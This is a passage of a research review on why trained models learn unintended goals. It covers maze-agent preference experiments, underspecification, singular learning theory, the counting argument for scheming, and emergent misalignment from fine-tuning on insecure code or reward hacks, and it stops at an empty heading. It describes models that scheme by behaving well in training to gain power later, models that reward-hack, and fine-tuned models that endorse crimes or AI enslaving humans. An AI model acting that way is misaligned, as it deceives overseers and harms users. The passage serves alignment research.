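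The researchers trained 108 agents in mazes that contained only the goal object, 12 with a single goal and 96 with two goals in sequence. They trained another 190 with an irrelevant second object in the maze, for a total of 298. The paper's count of 190 unique training pipelines presumably refers to this second group. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape the agent had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

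The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a Bradley–Terry model to three-quarters of the object pairs, which gave each object a score. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure measures consistency, because the scores come from the same agent's other choices. A simple attraction to crosses would also produce consistent choices.

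Agents often kept earlier goals after learning new ones. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. This fits the argument about identical rewards, since the second stage contained no blue diamonds and so a preference for them did not reduce the agent's reward. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and the agent learned less about the new feature. Shapes generally influenced preferences more than colours.

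### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces a network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, matching the number of colours and shapes. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ marks which features the object has. The matrix S describes how quickly the network learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects others. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^−v).

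For each stage of training, the method adjusts w by gradient ascent to increase

probability of reaching the goal + τ × entropy

The entropy term is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or not, so it stops the value from growing without limit. Without an irrelevant object, the gradient always points along Sᵀφ and reaches zero when v = 1/τ. If training continues until then, the result is

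new w = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

For example, suppose the network learns all features equally fast and never confuses them, so S is the identity matrix. Let 1/τ be 2 and start every number at zero.

| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

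In the second row, the blue diamond keeps its full value of 2 after training on red crosses. In the third row, red already contributes 1 to the value of a red cross, so training adds only 1 more, divided between red and cross. A red diamond is then worth 2.5 and a red cross only 2, although the agent trained on red crosses last. Reversing the order would change the result in the third row but not in the second. Brown and Young's agents likewise showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

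The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, which all 298 agents share. The table gives the average KL divergence between observed and predicted choices, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
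| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices gives an average divergence of 0.125, the lowest possible for any model that adds up feature values. Latent policy gradients therefore close about 89% of the gap between uniform guessing and that limit. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the pipelines, the average divergence was still only 0.153.

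Across all agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.03% after removing the outcome where the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model. There is strong evidence that training history matters, because predictions are much worse when based only on the last stage. The evidence that order matters is weaker, since ignoring it makes little difference across all agents, though it makes more difference when predicting two-stage agents from one-stage ones.

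### Why the result doesn't yet carry over to language models

Brown and Young built their objects from a short list of colours and shapes, so they knew in advance which features could matter. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model's behaviour. Brown and Young also assume that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, but in language the value of one feature can depend on another. For example, detailed instructions usually make an answer better, but they make an answer about building a weapon worse.

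The maze agents and language models are also trained differently. The maze agents started from random weights and went through one or two stages of training, all of which rewarded reaching an object. A language model first learns to predict text, without any reward for reaching a goal, and then goes through several kinds of further training. The equations have no term for text prediction, and Brown and Young didn't test pipelines longer than two stages. Their experiments also don't include anything like emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples changes behaviour broadly.

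Brown and Young also used only one network design and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent from a single random seed. The preference for shapes over colours probably reflects the design of image-processing networks, so the fitted values in S wouldn't apply to a language model. Estimating new values the same way would require training many models with different histories, which takes little compute for maze agents but an extremely large amount for large language models. It is unknown whether values fitted on small language models would hold for large ones.

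## Which of many fitting solutions training selects

Learning the wrong goal from correct rewards is one case of a broader problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (new examples from the same source as the training data). These models can still behave very differently in use.

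Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The parameter β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data reveal only this difference. For example, these three settings all produce growth of 10% a day:

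| β | D (days) | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.11 | 100 | 69% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

They found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a predictor can use one in place of another. The researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants, and all did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between predictors' scores on the two groups was only 0.135. They also retrained neural networks for images, language and medical records, changing only details such as the random seed. In every field, networks with nearly equal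 test scores differed on stress tests, each of which probes one kind of behaviour.

Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that misleads every accurate model. In one set of skin images, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so any model that predicted those data well had to use the ink. Retraining the model several times helps to tell the two problems apart. If the retrained copies disagree on a stress test, the data did not determine which solution training would select.

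### What loss and test scores leave out

Approximation, estimation and optimisation error all measure a loss in average performance. Two models can have the same values for all three and still act differently in a situation the average doesn't cover.

Maier and colleagues are right that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, but the shortfall may be tiny and harmless. To argue for serious harm, they treat the difference between the training data and the real world as a second flaw in the objective. They then apply El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on heavy-tailed errors and call severe failure under strong optimisation a plausible default, because the objective leaves so many dimensions of behaviour unconstrained. But those results depend on how often large gaps occur among the models that training can produce, which the number of unconstrained dimensions doesn't determine.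 Maier and colleagues also say that nobody can observe the relevant tail.

Their version of estimation error also combines two problems. A finite sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and its source can differ from the situations where the model is used. Collecting more data from the same source fixes only the first problem.

Standard generalisation bounds also address only the first problem. For a finished model tested on n new examples, the simplest bound places the true error rate on that kind of data within √(1.84/n) of the measured rate, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 examples, that is about 1.4 percentage points. Bounds that cover the choice of model during training add a term for how many models training could have chosen, but they still assume that future data come from the same source.

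Suppose a model fails only on one rare kind of situation, which makes up one in 1,000 situations in the training distribution. Its error rate there is 0.1%. If half of all situations after deployment are of that kind, the error rate rises to 50%. The bound still holds, because it applies only to the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues likewise describe a held-out test as a guarantee about average performance on data from that distribution.

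### A preference for simple functions

When several solutions fit the data, inductive bias determines which one a network learns, and neural networks seem to favour simple ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) cites a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 give wrong answers on most of the rest, but the network generalised to problems it hadn't seen.

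Ordinary training finds good solutions even though networks can also represent bad ones. Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%.

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which small language models learned which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later how to match nested brackets.

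Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. One explanation is that more settings of a network's weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. If so, even weights picked at random from all those that fit the data would usually give a simple function. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites Mingard and colleagues (2021) as evidence that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds roughly the same solutions as this random picking would.

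Another explanation is that gradient descent itself creates the preference. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs 2 and 1 and answer 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit. Gradient descent changes the weights only in proportion to the inputs, so if it starts from (0, 0) it ends at (2, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If it starts from (0, 5), it stays there because those weights already fit. For new inputs 0 and 1, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

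Gradient descent also learns some patterns faster than others. In a linear model, the error in a pattern shrinks like e^(−st) over training time t, where s measures the pattern's variance in the data. A pattern with ten times the variance takes a tenth of the time to learn, so a run that stops early has learned mainly the patterns with the most variance.

The network's design also matters, and the explanations are compatible. The networks trained to do badly don't show whether bad solutions are rare among the weights that fit the training data or gradient descent avoids them. If rarity is most of the reason training finds good solutions, a theory can leave out the path that training takes.

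### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed the best-known theory of this kind, singular learning theory, for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives every setting of the weights a probability. For each example, it multiplies a setting's probability by the probability which that setting gave to the correct answer, then rescales everything to add up to one. Let the loss L(w) be the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities. After n examples, the learner's probability for the weights w is proportional to

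prior(w) × e^(−nL(w))

We can compare two solutions by adding up this quantity over the weights near each one. A solution's free energy F is the negative logarithm of its total, so the solution with the lower free energy is more probable.

The total depends on the lowest loss L nearby and on how much room there is around it. Weights whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. What counts is therefore the volume of weights with a loss within about 1/n of L. For a small tolerance ε, the volume within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Setting ε to 1/n gives a total of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and so

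F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here log is the natural logarithm. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures effective complexity. Each halving of the tolerance takes λ more bits to specify the weights. These examples with two weights show how it works:

| Loss above the minimum | λ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | Both weights must be close to zero |
| w₁² | 1/2 | The second weight has no effect |
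| w₁² × w₂² | 1/2 | It is enough for one weight to be close to zero |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | The first weight can be less precise |

Classical statistics deals with cases like the first row, where a single setting is best and λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are "singular" because many settings compute the same function, and their λ can be much lower.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 15. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

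n / log n < 5 / 0.001 = 5,000

which holds up to about 54,500 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 50,000 examples the odds are about 60 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 60,000 they are about 150 to 1 for the complex one.

The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the prior. If the prior weighted the region around the simple solution 22,000 times more heavily, the switch would come at about 65,400 examples instead.

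If both solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly as the number of examples, n, raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 examples and a million to 1 after a million. More data of the same kind therefore makes the simpler solution more likely, whether or not the designers intended it.

### Is the intended solution the complicated one?

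*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper, applies this formula to alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss but is complex, because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions. A shortcut that follows the specification on most training inputs has a slightly higher loss but may be much simpler. A Bayesian learner could then settle on the shortcut even though the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

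The formula shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on the sizes of the gaps in loss and in λ. With a trillion examples, a loss advantage of one millionth outweighs a difference in λ of up to about 36,000, which may be a small difference for a network with billions of weights. The paper doesn't estimate either gap for a real model.

The simpler solution is sometimes the better one. In one experiment that the paper cites, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. They first approached a solution that worked on new problems and had a low estimated λ, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems.

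Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment needs a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure. They answer the objection that trial and error has worked so far by arguing that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to make high-pressure ones safe. They concede it is "quite plausible" that networks are too complicated to understand well enough for safety.

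### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Gradient descent can stay at a simple solution long after the formula favours a complex one, because reaching the complex one may require passing through worse settings. Wang and Murfet call the match between the two kinds of learning a hypothesis, not a theorem. Researchers therefore test the Bayesian theory's predictions on networks trained by gradient descent.

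*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. Regret G replaces the loss, so the free energy becomes nG + λ log n, where n is now the number of runs the agent has learned from. Earlier policies produced many of those runs, so the calculation weights each run by how likely the policy being evaluated is to take the same actions, relative to the policy that produced the run.

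The extension needs a rule for converting rewards into probabilities. Elliott and colleagues make a policy's probability shrink exponentially with its regret. The scale of the rewards then matters, as it does with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward roughly halves the number of runs before a switch.

The theorem requires that no run can earn more reward than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent a best policy, but it can fail where an agent can get lucky. For policies that are only locally best, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimate, which researchers have to check case by case. This limits the theorem's most interesting prediction, which is about simple policies that fall short of the best.

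Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a version of the cheese-in-the-corner maze from the experiments on minimax regret. In the run they show in detail, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. At first, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose.

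This fits the prediction that agents progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. It doesn't test whether the switches happen when the formula predicts, since Elliott and colleagues derive only qualitative predictions for gradient descent. In the final stage, the estimated λ fell gradually in every run while the policy barely changed. So λ depends on how the weights implement a policy as well as on what the agent does.

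### Changing the solution without changing the right answers

Wang and Murfet went further and tried to control which solution a network learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was badly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers matched. The first rule classifies all the omitted strings correctly and the second classifies none of them correctly, so accuracy on those strings shows which rule a network has learned.

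For each training string, the researchers estimated how giving it more weight would change λ for each rule. They found that strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting rule more complex but barely affected the counting rule. They added more of these "almost nested" strings and trained 100 new networks. All 100 learned to count, and their average accuracy on the missing strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for 100 networks trained on the original data.

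Both rules reject the added strings, so the new data contained no information about which rule was right. An example can therefore influence which goal a model learns without distinguishing between the goals. Retraining can also fail as a test for underspecification, since all 100 networks agreed even though the data still permitted both rules.

Wang and Murfet's second intervention raised average accuracy to 0.497, as they had hoped, but not for the reason they expected. They added strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, expecting this to make the counting rule more complex. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and it fell more for nesting. They suggest that their estimates, which assume tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

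The original data also produced a mixture of the two rules. If λ differed by even 1 between them, the Bayesian formula would make one rule overwhelmingly likely after a few thousand examples. Earlier work on this task found that the proportions depend on the network's design, the regularisation (a penalty that restrains the weights) and the random starting weights. This suggests that the starting point of gradient descent has an effect the formula doesn't capture.

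Wang and Murfet could target the two rules because they knew both and had networks that had learned each one. They also tested the approach on a 3-million-parameter language model. There they targeted a mechanism that researchers had also already identified, which continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the relevant tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the mechanism from forming, and giving them more weight made it form sooner.

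### The counting argument for scheming

Some researchers try to predict what training will select by counting the possibilities, without knowing training's inductive bias. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming sets out the best-known version of this argument. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. It could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve them all, whereas a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore far more possible schemers, so, according to the argument, training will probably produce one.

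Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. In the addition example, functions that fit the 992 training problems and fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that add correctly, yet training finds a solution that generalises. They think the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any.

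The principle gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same criticism of assigning equal probabilities to the possible goals of future AI systems, but accepts that ignorance is at least a reason to be uncertain about those goals.

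Evan Hubinger and others reply that Belrose and Pope should count algorithms instead of functions, because training selects an algorithm. A function is a list of inputs and outputs, and many different programs can compute the same one. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long. A rule that takes 8 bits to state leaves 12 bits free, so 4,096 programs implement it. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs do. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, and it predicts that a network will learn addition instead of memorising 992 answers. The coefficient λ has a similar role for neural networks, because it reflects how many nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

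This reply explains why networks generalise, but it makes the case for scheming depend on how complex schemers are as well as how many schemer goals are possible. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible schemer goals and one intended goal. If each schemer takes 5 more bits to specify than the intended model, schemers outnumber intended models by about 31 to 1. If each takes 15 more bits, intended models outnumber schemers by about 33 to 1. Nobody knows the real figures for neural networks, and critics of the reply doubt that counts of programs apply to them at all.

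The number of bits in a program also doesn't measure how much computation it needs. A schemer needs extra computation to keep track of both its real aim and the behaviour its trainers expect. If training favours programs that need little computation, scheming is less likely.

Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument. Many goals would lead to scheming, and he sees no strong evidence that training avoids them, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. He thinks that networks' ability to generalise counts against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also makes scheming unlikely.

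Belrose and Pope offer some reasons to think it does. For example, networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Such a low estimate has to rest on their claims about inductive bias, because refuting the counting argument removes one argument for scheming without providing evidence against it. The essay states those claims only briefly and doesn't test them on models capable of scheming.

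Some in the later debate cited CoinRun as evidence that training usually teaches the intended goal. Moving the coin in a small share of training levels was enough to make agents pursue it, although many stranger goals would also have fitted those levels. Others replied that a capable schemer would collect the coin in every training level, whatever its goal, to avoid correction. CoinRun agents can't plan this way, so their success is weak evidence about models that can.

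## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a particular task, but the training data does not specify most of the model's behaviour. Coding exercises, for example, contain no information about how to answer someone who says they are bored. Developers usually expect such answers to stay the same, but they sometimes become much worse.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes the best-known case, first reported in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment. On new coding tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazi ideology, recommended crimes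 or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

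The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a class. Training on these examples did not cause similar misalignment, and neither did training on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intention behind the examples matters as well as their content. A base model, which has had only pretraining, also became misaligned after training on the insecure code, so safety training isn't the cause.

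Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the same kind of data, with two random seeds each, and seven never became misaligned. Three became misaligned with only one seed, and two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both. That size threshold may be specific to insecure code, since Betley and colleagues cite work in which bad medical, financial or sports advice made models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters misaligned.

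### When the narrow lesson is reward hacking

Few developers would train a model on insecure code by accident, but a flawed proxy can easily teach reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that reward hacking learnt in realistic training spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Framing the hacking differently during training reduced the spread. Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, found that even hacks on harmless tasks can have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein note, however, that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen3 models.

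An exploit can earn the same reward whether or not the instructions permit it, so the reward function alone can't explain why training changes behaviour broadly under one framing but not the other.

Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar change of framing, which they call inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt asks for the bad behaviour, so a model that produces it is only following instructions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but that targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. A model that rarely misbehaves on ordinary questions can therefore still do so in certain contexts.

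### Training data as evidence about an author

According to the inference account, the behaviour spreads because narrow training changes what kind of author the model imitates. Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many authors, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. This later training doesn't necessarily erase the others, just as the maze agents kept earlier goals after learning new ones. Helpful assistants rarely write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, so examples of such code are evidence that a different kind of author wrote them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes a version of this account called the persona selection model, in which fine-tuning shifts the assistant towards malicious or subversive characters.

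We can write the account as a Bayesian update:

P(author | examples) ∝ P(author) × P(examples | author)

Suppose there are three possible authors. A helpful author writes insecure code in 10% of ordinary coding tasks. A broadly malicious author and one who is malicious only in code each do so in 80%. The first row of the table gives the starting probabilities. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

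| Insecure examples seen | Helpful | Broadly malicious | Malicious only in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 37.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 89.0% | 8.9% |

The broadly malicious author and the one who is malicious only in code are equally likely to write insecure code, so the first stays ten times as probable as the second however many examples the model sees. The breadth of the change therefore comes entirely from the starting probabilities. If users ask for vulnerable code and all three authors comply equally often, the examples give no information about the author and the probabilities stay at their starting values, which matches the teaching control.

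Taken literally, the example predicts too strong an effect. After 6,000 examples, the probability of a helpful author would be essentially zero, yet 80% of GPT-4o's answers on the selected questions were not misaligned. A malicious author may often give ordinary answers, but then the predicted rate of misaligned answers depends on how often, which is another number nobody knows in advance.

### Small updates that add up

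The accumulation account doesn't need an author. Each training step changes weights that improve the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated answers. For a small step of size η in direction u, the log-odds of a harmful answer to question q change by about

η × (u · ∇M_q)

where ∇M_q is the direction in weight space that raises those log-odds fastest. A single step hardly matters, but many steps in similar directions do. If each of 375 steps adds 0.01 to the log-odds, a harmful answer that started with a probability of 0.5% ends with a probability of about 18%.

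On this account, even harmless training should cause some drift. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured the first training step of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. For every kind of real text tested, the step pointed slightly towards misaligned answers. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat. Adding a teaching request to the same insecure code weakened the push by about 7%. Intention therefore had an effect from the first step, but a small one compared with the drift that any training seems to cause.

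A similar pattern appears in finished models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. It is hard to see why good answers would suggest a malicious author.

The timing of the change is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task, on average, at the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically detectable. They recommend stopping training there. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and saw coding performance continue to improve after misalignment appeared, so they doubt that early stopping is enough. Both findings are compatible with misalignment building up gradually, since a small change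 can exist well before a test can detect it.

### A broad change may be easier to learn

According to the efficiency account, a model becomes broadly harmful because this is an easier way to fit the bad examples than becoming harmful on one topic. Soligo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Zhang and colleagues summarise that paper's evidence as measures of efficiency and stability that favour the general solution. The idea resembles the preference for simple solutions in the free-energy formula, but it concerns a change to an existing model.

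A small linear example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has one weight for harmful answers on every topic and another for harmful answers about medicine. Raising the shared weight by 1 adds 3 to the log-odds of a harmful answer on any topic, while raising the medical weight by 1 adds 1 on medical questions only. Training must raise the log-odds on medical questions by 5.

| Solution | Shared weight | Medical weight | Size of change | Effect on medicine | Effect on other topics |
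|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 4.5 |

Starting from zero, gradient descent again finds the smallest change that fits the data, which relies mostly on the shared weight. This change is less than a third the size of the narrow one, and 90% of its effect carries over to other topics. The training data doesn't rule this out because it contains no examples from those topics.

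Adding good answers on other topics should therefore make training less likely to produce the broad solution. Betley and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. But the inference account also predicts this, because a malicious author would be unlikely to write so many good answers.

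Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a run with clearly better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. In most of their other experiments too, misalignment grew as training loss fell. This fits the efficiency account, but the schedules may all have led to the same solution, so the search doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare or hard to reach.

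### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf designed his main experiment to distinguish the inference account from the accumulation account. If the model already represents different kinds of author, blocking that representation during training should prevent the spread. If the spread is a by-product of many scattered changes, blocking a few directions should make little difference.

To find the representation before any harmful training, he had the model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. For each of four unrelated domains, the difference in the model's internal activations gave a few directions that define a persona subspace. These subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. He then either removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or added them to the original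 model without fine-tuning.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, at the highest dose within the planned range | 45.4% |

Adding a random vector to the original model caused no misalignment. But removing the persona subspace also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Under every account, a narrow lesson that the model doesn't learn won't spread. Nadaf acknowledges that he can't tell whether the intervention removed a misaligned persona or the ability to portray any bad character. Removing the same directions after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so either the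 model could still produce the trained behaviour without those directions or the later intervention was weaker.

The results count against a version of the accumulation account in which the relevant changes are spread evenly over the network. They don't distinguish the inference account from the efficiency account, because a shared direction that already affects every topic would make a broad change easy to learn.

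Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. On the inference account this should strengthen the effect, because bad advice on several topics is better explained by a malicious author than by an author with one weakness. The probability of misaligned answers rose more than the separate effects of the four domains could explain, but the result reversed when he also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers. By the judge's ratings, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after training on four domains and 15.4% on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance. An increase alone would not distinguish the two accounts, because the efficiency account also predicts one. In the linear example, training on four bad topics instead of one raises the share of the effect that carries over to other topics from 90% to 97%.

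The teaching control, which provides much of the support for the inference account, did not reduce misalignment in this model. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with teaching requests.

### Is the result really a persona?

Other experiments have found that directions associated with characters can control misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models and found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When the researchers strengthened individual features directly, up to 62% of an aligned model's answers became misaligned. The researchers then traced these features to web documents, which included many stories about villains.

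Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. One explanation is that a story about a villain doesn't imply that the assistant is a villain. Another is that the questions and answers look more like the tests than the documents do.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. Costa and Vicente found signs that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play any character consistently. They had models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised it to 48%, so part of the change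 comes from fine-tuning in general. A switch of author wouldn't by itself explain why assigned characters become less distinct and less stable.

### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of harmful behaviour depends on how similarly the original model represents a new prompt and the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

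That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers correlated averages over groups of prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best-performing layer of each network, although the pattern held across many layers. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to lie closer to the training data. The insecure code dataset showed no strong relationship of this kind.

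Experiments that change the format support the argument. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues found that insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a code format. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, with those instructions removed from the training data. GPT-4o's misalignment was strongest when the test questions were structured like the training prompts.

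Li and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't acquire a general evil persona. When they instructed models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, they found no consistent relationship between distance and harm. In one model, they took the misalignment direction from a version trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on medical advice, whose misalignment then rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

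These results rule out a complete switch of character that affects all prompts equally. But a Bayesian learner could treat insecure code as stronger evidence about who writes technical answers than about who gives relationship advice, so the effect of similarity is compatible with a more flexible inference account. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question can also change how harmful the answers are, but distance had almost no correlation with those changes.

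In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call the cause contested. They argue that nobody can yet test the explanations against each other, because the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods. Nadaf's experiment is a partial exception, though it covers only two accounts and one model. Domingues and colleagues propose a common benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. When they applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. An explanation that predicted only the overall rate would miss these differences.

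### Predicting the effect before training

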